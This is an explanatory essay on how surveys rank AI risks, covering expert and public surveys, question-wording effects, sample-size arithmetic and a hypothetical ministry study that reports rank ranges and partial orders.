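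The concern ranking could have the opposite bias, because a risk with many specialists on the panel has many potential supporters. This doesn't seem to have decided the ranking, though, since lack of transparency had 163 specialists, more than any other risk, and still missed the top five.

The severity scale probably lowered overreliance's ratings. It described ten kinds of harm, including deaths, financial loss, privacy and damage to democracy, but not losing the ability to think for oneself, so any expert who worried about that had no obvious place to record it. Overreliance was also at the top of the Collective Intelligence Project's 2023 public exercise, so on this risk the experts' concerns look more like the public's than their severity ratings do.

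How the list was divided may also have affected the concern ranking. Three of the 24 risks were about false or manipulative information. If disinformation and loss of consensus reality had been a single item, it would have ranked first, ahead of weapons and cyberattacks, unless more than about three-quarters of the people who chose loss of consensus reality also chose disinformation.

MIT's *Delphi findings* presents severity, likelihood and concern separately and lets readers sort the risks in different ways. This is more useful than a combined list because an insurer may care most about the chance of catastrophe, and a school more about overreliance.

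Saeri and colleagues also asked who was most vulnerable to each risk and who was responsible for dealing with it. Experts considered users and other affected people the most vulnerable, but assigned most of the responsibility to governments, regulators, standards bodies and developers of general-purpose AI. The severity ranking did not use these answers, but if Friedman's findings apply to AI, they may predict the public's priorities better than severity does.

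### What the experts meant by catastrophe

Experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophe by 2030 under business as usual. This figure needs careful reading because "catastrophic" outcomes included more than a million deaths, losses above $100 billion, and global democratic collapse.

These thresholds are far from equivalent. Equating a $100 billion loss with a million deaths values each death at $100,000, whereas US government departments commonly value preventing one death at more than $10 million. By that standard, a million deaths would be at least a hundred times worse than the financial threshold. MIT FutureTech, the research group that co-led the study, told experts to use the highest level that applied to any kind of harm, so an expert who expected a risk to cost companies $150 billion and kill nobody should have called it catastrophic.

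A headline about a 10% chance of catastrophe will make many readers think of mass death, but the published percentages don't separate the probability of deaths from that of financial losses. After a pilot, Saeri and colleagues raised the monetary threshold for catastrophe from $10 billion because some AI-related risks already exceed that amount every year. They acknowledge that small changes to the definitions could push individual risks above or below 10%.

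Readers shouldn't combine the 18 probabilities into one figure either, because the categories overlap and one disaster could lead to another, as the researchers caution in MIT Sloan's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026).

The researchers described the mitigation scenario only briefly to avoid anchoring experts on a particular budget, so one expert may have imagined stronger security testing while another imagined an international treaty. The experts' estimate of the chance of catastrophe from dangerous capabilities fell by about 10 points under this scenario, but this doesn't show what any specific policy would achieve. Risks with a higher starting probability could also fall by more points.

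The panel may be more alarmed than AI experts in general. People who volunteer for a survey about AI risk probably tend to be worried about it. Saeri and colleagues also note that specialists often give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than skilled forecasters do. About 79% of the panel came from Europe or North America.

### Experts and voters

Gruetzemacher, Pilditch and colleagues (2024) surveyed 120 AI experts and 400 registered American voters for *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks*. Both groups rated the likelihood and impact of the same 18 scenarios, from privacy violations to civilisational collapse.

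Voters rated the risks as more likely and more harmful than experts did, but the two groups' rankings were more similar than their ratings. Both groups considered existential risks less likely than economic and ethical ones but much more harmful. The main differences were that voters ranked misuse, such as terrorists using AI weapons, higher on both measures, and considered existential risks more likely than experts did.

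A single ranking from these answers would depend on how the analyst combined likelihood with impact. Suppose a voter gives civilisational collapse 2 out of 5 for likelihood and 5 for impact, and gives privacy violations 4 and 3. Adding the scores produces a tie at 7, while multiplying them puts privacy ahead by 12 to 10. But if each step up in impact represents ten times as much harm, multiplying likelihood by harm puts collapse ahead by a factor of 50. The survey data can't show which method is right, because respondents didn't say how much worse a 5 is than a 3.

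Gruetzemacher and colleagues also surveyed a different kind of expert from those on the Delphi panel. They emailed 8,000 researchers who had published at leading machine-learning conferences, most of whom did not take part. These researchers mainly build or study AI systems, while many of the Delphi panelists study the systems' dangers. Researchers who develop AI may have an incentive to play down its risks, and specialists in AI risk may have an incentive to exaggerate them. The finding that voters are more worried than experts might not have held if voters had been compared with the Delphi panel.

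A larger Pew Research Center comparison, published in 2025, found clearer disagreement about particular risks. Pew surveyed 5,410 American adults and 1,013 AI experts identified through AI conferences. The two groups were almost equally likely to be highly concerned about inaccurate information (66% of the public and 70% of experts) and bias (55% of each). But 56% of the public were highly concerned about job loss, compared with 25% of experts. High concern about job loss was therefore about as common as high concern about bias among the public, but 30 percentage points less common among experts.

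Friedman's results suggest two explanations for that gap. Experts may have expected fewer jobs to disappear, which is a disagreement about facts. Or they may have expected similar losses but minded less, perhaps because they thought their own jobs were safe or that the benefits would be worth it. Researchers could help distinguish these explanations by asking both groups how many jobs AI will eliminate, and then how bad a stated number of losses would be.

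### Experts are affected by wording too

Question wording affects experts' answers too. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), Katja Grace of the research organisation AI Impacts and her co-authors reported a survey of 2,778 AI researchers that included split-ballot experiments.

One version of a question asked when machines would be able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than human workers. The combined forecast gave a 50% chance by 2047. Another version asked the same about every *occupation*, and the 50% date was 2116. An occupation is largely a collection of tasks, so the dates should have been close, but they were 69 years apart.

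The extinction questions produced a smaller inconsistency. The median researcher gave a 5% probability that future AI advances would cause human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment. The median was 10% when the question asked about the same outcome resulting from humans' inability to control advanced AI. Losing control is only one way AI advances could cause this outcome, so its probability can't logically be higher. Naming a cause probably made the outcome easier to imagine, much as unpacking a category does.

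The forecasts are out of date, because the researchers answered in late 2023 and AI has advanced a lot since then, but the wording effects are still relevant to any survey that asks experts about unfamiliar risks. The Delphi study gave all its experts the same description of each risk, so its results can't show how much the 10% figures would have changed if "AI pursuing its own goals" had been worded as "humans losing control of AI".

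## A survey design that measures its own influence on the ranking

Organisers can't ask about AI risks without influencing the ranking, but they can measure much of that influence. To do so, they randomly give people different versions of the survey and report how far each risk moves between versions. The whole procedure has seven steps:

1. Fix the decision that the ranking will inform and the criterion people should use.
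2. Put an open question to a separate sample.
3. Build the list from their answers and an expert taxonomy.
4. Shuffle the items for everyone, and randomly assign people to different lists, wordings and answer formats.
5. Have some people deliberate, and compare them with a control group.
6. Choose the main counting rule in advance, and publish the results of the others too.
7. Report the range of ranks for each risk, and claim that one risk ranks above another only if it does so in every version.

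Most of this design is ordinary good practice. *Best Practices for Survey Research*, a guide from the American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR), already suggests running an experiment when researchers don't know which wording is best. The last step has the largest effect on what organisers can claim.

### What to ask and what to list

Ovadya and colleagues say that a democratic process needs a remit (the decision to be made) and a constituent population (the people on whose behalf it is made). A ministry might ask adult residents, "Which of these harms from AI should the government work on first over the next two years?" That question specifies the criterion, the place and the time frame. In Yeager and colleagues' experiment, changes of that kind raised the share of answers naming the environment from 1% to 25%. Specifying these details adds no expense, but it makes the results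 harder to reuse. An insurer who wants to know which harm people consider most likely would need another survey.

The open question should go to a separate sample because people tend to repeat what earlier questions mentioned. Pew Research Center's *Writing Survey Questions* recommends putting such questions near the start of a questionnaire for the same reason. If 1% of the public would volunteer a concern, the chance of hearing it at least once from 300 people is

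1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 95%.

Sorting the answers accounts for most of the cost. The main limitation is memory, since Bond and colleagues' participants left out nearly half of the objectives they later recognised as their own. Organisers therefore need a source besides respondents' memory.

The MIT AI Risk Repository is a sensible source of risks for the survey. *The AI risk repository* (Slattery, 2026) describes two ways of sorting them. One is by cause, including whether a human or an AI system is responsible and whether the harm is intentional. The other is by effect, which suits a public survey better. *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?* (MIT AI Risk Initiative) lists seven domains of effects, divided into 24 subdomains.

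Organisers should write all their items at the same level of detail, because a broad item and a narrow one can attract very different support. In January 2002, Pew Research Center asked Americans whether President Bush should focus on domestic or foreign policy, and 52% chose domestic policy while 34% chose foreign policy. When the alternative was "the war on terrorism", only 33% chose domestic policy and 52% chose the war on terrorism. No level of detail is neutral, so it is useful to write two lists, each at a different level.

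People can rank seven items, but 24 are probably too many. Saeri and colleagues could use all 24 because their respondents were experts. For the public, an organiser could show each person eight of the risks at random, but only a third of the sample would then judge each risk, so the sample would have to be three times as large.

The organisers should publish their rules for merging and removing items before they read the answers. One workable rule is to merge two items only if the same action by the same body would deal with both. They should remove nonsense, abuse and answers that aren't about AI, but keep demands they can't meet. The Collective Intelligence Project removed such demands in 2023. Applying these rules still takes judgment, so it helps to publish a log of every merger and removal, and to record whether each item came from the public, the taxonomy or both.

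### Running every defensible version

The idea of trying many versions comes from multiverse analysis, which researchers use to test how much a result depends on their own choices. They list the defensible options at each stage of a study, run all the combinations that make sense and report every result. *Multicurious* (Short, Breznau and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with three ways to measure something, two ways to clean the data, three statistical models and two ways to estimate them. Together these produce 3 × 2 × 3 × 2 = 36 possible results, and a normal paper reports only one of them.

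Specification-curve analysis is a closely related method. It plots the results of different analyses from smallest to largest, marks the choices behind each result underneath, and tests all the results together. In *Specification Curve*, Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson (2015) applied it to a claim that hurricanes with feminine names kill more people because people take them less seriously. They found 1,728 reasonable ways to analyse the data. The estimates ranged from one fewer death to 12 more, and most had the predicted sign, but only 37 analyses individually supported the original finding.

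For the joint test, Simonsohn and colleagues shuffled the names among the hurricanes, so that any link between names and deaths was due to chance, and reran all 1,728 analyses. They repeated this many times to see what the whole set of results would look like if names didn't matter.

Analysts can rerun the hurricane data as often as they like, but in a survey of AI risks they can't show someone a second list as though she had never seen the first. The survey therefore has to randomly assign different people to different lists, wordings and formats. Analysts can compare counting rules without separate groups, because applying every rule to the same answers takes very little extra work.

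Versions of a survey can all be defensible and still measure different things. Short and colleagues therefore distinguish defensible options from equivalent ones. For instance, two scores for the same behavioural task may both be common in the literature, though one measures overall accuracy and the other corrects for a person's bias towards one answer. They recommend keeping only the equivalent options if the aim is to test a single effect.

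For AI risks, "the most important problem today" and "the most serious problem in the future" are both good questions, but they aren't equivalent, so each should get its own ranking. "Loss of control over AI" and "AI systems ignoring human instructions" are closer to equivalent, and belong in the same comparison if the organisers would have been happy to use either wording. Some pairs will be hard to classify, and the organisers should say which ones.

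The extra versions take time to program and test. Like shuffling, they can't reveal the effect of anything that is the same for every respondent, such as the sponsor's name.

An organiser who repeats the survey should keep at least one old version unchanged. AAPOR advises, "If you want to measure change, don't change the measure." If half the sample gets the old list and half gets a new one, the organiser can update the list without mistaking the new list's effect for a change in public opinion.

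### How many people the comparison needs

Suppose about half of respondents put job loss in their top two, and the organisers want to detect a 5-point difference between two versions. By convention, they accept a 5% risk of a false alarm and want an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, which statisticians call 80% power. The number of people needed for each version is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 2 × 0.5 × 0.5 / 0.05² ≈ 1,570.

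The 1.96 comes from the 5% false-alarm rate and the 0.84 from the 80% power. Two versions need about 3,140 people in total.

The organisers can test a second design choice with the same sample. If they cross two lists with two formats, they get four groups of 785. They can then compare the two groups that saw one list with the two that saw the other, and regroup them by format to compare the formats. Both comparisons use all 3,140 people.

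Detecting a 5-point difference between the list's effects in the two formats takes four times as many people, about 12,560. Testing five risks at once, with a standard correction for multiple tests, raises the basic figure of 1,570 people per version to about 2,340. If weighting the sample makes the estimates 1.5 times as variable, the figure rises to about 2,360 even for a single risk.

The table shows what a smaller sample can detect.

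| Total sample | People per version | Smallest difference detected with 80% power |
|---|---|---|
| 3,140 | 1,570 | 5 points |
| 2,000 | 1,000 | 6.3 points |
| 1,000 | 500 | 8.9 points |
| 400 | 200 | 14 points |

In a survey of 1,000 people, the organisers would miss a 6-point effect slightly more than half the time. Six points was the average size of the significant order effects in Chen and colleagues' climate surveys. So if such a survey finds no significant difference between two lists, its organisers shouldn't conclude that the choice of list had no effect.

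Organisers with less money should drop the comparisons between effects first, then the deliberating group, then the alternative wordings. They should keep the second list the longest, because the largest effects in earlier experiments came from what was on the list. Simulated respondents aren't a good substitute for the missing groups, because the simulated panels in Jang and colleagues' test ended up on the opposite side from the real one.

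### Adding a group that deliberates

Randomly assigning respondents to different versions of the survey shows how the questions affect their answers, but not whether they would keep the same priorities after learning more. To find that out, the organisers can randomly invite some respondents to a deliberative forum and leave the rest as controls. Both groups should answer the same survey versions before and after the forum.

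vTaiwan, a public consultation process in Taiwan, held a roundtable on AI regulation in December 2024 and tracked how opinions shifted during its workshops, as Yang and Bachmann (2025), in *Bridging Voting and Deliberation with Algorithms*, report.

Adding a deliberating group is by far the most expensive step. Asking everyone the same questions beforehand reduces the number of people needed, because analysts can adjust for each person's initial answers. If people's first and second answers correlate at 0.6, the sample needed falls by 36%, from 1,570 to about 1,000 per group. But only 38.9% of the people invited to Meta's 2023 forum completed it. At that rate, organisers would have to invite about 2,600 people to get 1,000 participants, and those who took part might differ from those who didn't. Also sending the final survey to the no-shows would help analysts check for such differences.

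The deliberating group's ranking should appear beside the main result, and not count as another version of it, because it answers a different question.

### An invented example

In a hypothetical study, a ministry asks 3,140 adults which harms from AI it should work on first. Half see a list of five risks, and the other half see the same list plus unreliable answers, overreliance and privacy. Half of each group ranks the risks and the rest rate them from 0 to 10, which makes four groups of 785.

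The analysts remove the three extra items from the long-list answers, so that all four groups cover the same five risks. They turn each person's ratings into an order, splitting ties evenly. They then rank the risks within each group under three rules: first choices, the Borda count and the number of two-way contests each risk wins. The four groups and three rules give 2 × 2 × 3 = 12 versions of the ranking. Each cell below gives a risk's rank under the three rules, in that order.

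| Risk | Short list, ranked | Short list, rated | Long list, ranked | Long list, rated | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Job loss | 2, 1, 2 | 1, 2, 2 | 2, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1 | 1–2 |
| Misinformation | 3, 2, 1 | 3, 1, 1 | 4, 3, 3 | 4, 3, 3 | 1–4 |
| Criminal use | 4, 3, 3 | 4, 3, 3 | 3, 2, 2 | 3, 2, 2 | 2–4 |
| Loss of control | 1, 4, 4 | 2, 5, 5 | 1, 4, 4 | 2, 5, 5 | 1–5 |
| Bias | 5, 5, 5 | 5, 4, 4 | 5, 5, 5 | 5, 4, 4 | 4–5 |

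Five risks make ten pairs, and the order of four pairs is the same in all 12 versions. Job loss always ranks above criminal use and bias, and both misinformation and criminal use always rank above bias. This is a partial order, meaning one that leaves some pairs unranked. In symbols, x ranks above y if

rᵥ(x) < rᵥ(y) for every version v,

where rᵥ(x) is the rank of x in version v.

The ranges alone would not have shown three of these four results. For example, job loss and criminal use each rank second in some versions, so their ranges overlap, but job loss ranks above criminal use in every version. Analysts therefore need to compare each pair within each version.

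The table also helps explain why the other pairs are unsettled. Misinformation ranks above criminal use in all six versions with the short list and below it in all six with the long one. Perhaps people who saw the short list chose misinformation to complain about chatbots' mistakes, while those who saw the long list could choose "unreliable answers" instead. The rank of loss of control depends mainly on the counting rule. It comes first or second when only first choices are counted, and fourth or fifth otherwise, because a large minority puts it first and most other people put it last.

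The ministry should also check whether chance could explain the order of two risks. Suppose that in the group that rated the short list, criminal use gets 13% of first choices and bias gets 10%. With 785 people, the margin of error on that gap is about 3.3 points, so their order could be due to chance. The ministry should then drop its claim about those two risks, which leaves three claims.

This is a strict test. A real difference that has an 80% chance of showing up in each of four independent groups has only a 41% chance (0.8⁴) of showing up in all four. But a false difference would have to appear by chance in every group to pass.

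Chance will also cause some of the differences in rank between groups. To estimate how much, the analysts can use the hurricane test, repeatedly shuffling the record of which list and format each person received. If the ranks differ more between groups in the real data than in 95% of the shuffled datasets, the design probably affected the answers.

### Whether a partial order is any use

Ministers and journalists usually want one list. The ministry can give them one, ordered by its main counting rule, as long as it prints the range beside each risk. With the Borda count and all four groups combined, the list would be job loss, misinformation, criminal use, loss of control and bias. Some newspapers will leave out the ranges, as they do margins of error. They may be more likely to print a sentence written for them, such as "People put job loss ahead of bias however we asked, but the rank of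 loss of control depended on how we counted."

A more serious worry is that three or four settled pairs are too few to act on. How much this matters depends on the decision. If the ministry can fund only one programme, it can rule out criminal use and bias, because job loss ranks above both every time. It can then choose among the remaining three on other grounds, such as cost or how much a government could achieve.

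A government could also commit in advance to follow the survey where the order is settled and hold a citizens' panel on the rest. In the Swiss city of Winterthur, 37 randomly selected residents took part in a scheme to distribute 381,500 francs of arts funding. Yang and Bachmann report that the residents decided to allocate half the budget using a voting rule and the other half by deliberation. They chose 18 projects with the rule and 17 through discussion.

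The partial order would also be stronger if the ministry had considered its counting rules more carefully. Suppose it had ruled out counting by first choices beforehand, because it planned to work on several harms at once. In the remaining eight versions, loss of control always ranks below job loss, misinformation and criminal use, so seven of the ten pairs keep the same order, before any check for chance. If the ministry made the same decision after seeing the table, it would look like an attempt to push loss of control down the ranking.

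The organisers should register all the versions in advance, as well as the main rule. Registering only one rule stops them from choosing a favourite later, but Short and colleagues point out that it doesn't show whether the result would survive a different choice. Because a claim that one risk ranks above another has to hold in every version, adding a version can only remove claims, and someone who dislikes a result could remove it by adding a strange enough questionnaire.

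Economists have had a similar argument about statistical models. Simonsohn and colleagues describe a test by Edward Leamer that counts a relationship as robust only if it is significant in every model, and a later test by Xavier Sala-i-Martin that uses a weighted average across the models. Averaging would give the ministry a complete list, with average ranks of 1.4 for job loss, 2.6 for misinformation, 2.8 for criminal use, 3.5 for loss of control and 4.7 for bias.

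But the average depends on which versions the ministry ran. If it had added a second long list that produced the same ranks as the first, misinformation's average would have become 2.83 and criminal use's 2.67, and the two would have changed places. This is the clone problem again, with near-duplicate questionnaires instead of near-duplicate risks. An average is fine as a summary if the organisers publish the weights, but the partial order is a safer basis for claims because an exact duplicate can't change it.

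Sorting open answers into categories requires further judgment, whether people or language models do it. *Responsible AI Integration in Survey Research* (Rothschild, Marlar and colleagues, 2026) reviews the evidence on models. Mellon and colleagues had several models sort English respondents' answers about the most important issue into 50 categories, and the best was within 1 percentage point of human coders' accuracy. Von der Heyde and colleagues had models sort Germans' reasons for taking part in surveys, and only one with additional training for the task did well enough. Small changes to a model's instructions can also change the categories it assigns.

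This design limits the damage from inconsistent coding, because the open answers decide only which concerns go on the list. If three mentions are enough to list a concern, it makes no difference whether the coder finds 10 or 20. The organisers can also code the answers twice, with different people or different instructions, and include any concern found either time.

### What to publish

In June 2026, AAPOR's members amended *The Code of Professional Ethics and Practices* (2026), partly to deal with AI. The code requires researchers to publish the exact wording and presentation of their questions with their results. They must include any earlier context that might reasonably have influenced the answers, which covers most order effects. They must also say who paid for the research, whether people or software coded the answers, what they used AI for and how humans checked it. Data that an AI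 model generated shouldn't be called a "poll" or "survey."

Researchers need to provide some items only if asked, within 30 days of the request. These include images shown to respondents and enough detail to reproduce any index or statistical model. AAPOR also expects researchers to share anonymised data on request, though they can withhold it for up to a year.

The code doesn't specifically cover how researchers built their list of options. Organisers of a risk ranking should publish that process with the results, including the log of options they merged or removed. They should also publish the table of ranks for every version and, if privacy allows, each person's anonymised answers. Anyone who prefers another counting rule can then try it.

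### A version for small organisations

A charity or small standards body can't survey 3,140 people, but it can do most of this with 400 people and two versions of one questionnaire.

A survey team should start by writing down, in one sentence, the decision the survey will inform. It can then ask 100 people the open question, which gives a 95% chance of hearing any given concern that at least 3% would volunteer. Comparing the answers with the repository's seven domains will show whether a whole kind of harm is missing. A list of about eight risks is enough.

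Ratings are the best format for a small survey, because one set of answers gives a mean, a share above a threshold and a Borda count. The survey software can shuffle the risks with no extra work. Half the respondents should get a different list that splits one broad risk into parts or adds a few related risks. With 200 people per list, only differences of about 14 percentage points or more will show up reliably, so the comparison can catch only serious problems with the list.

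The organisation can skip the deliberation and the alternative wordings. It should report the risks in two or three groups instead of numbering them from one to eight, and print the question and both lists on the same page.
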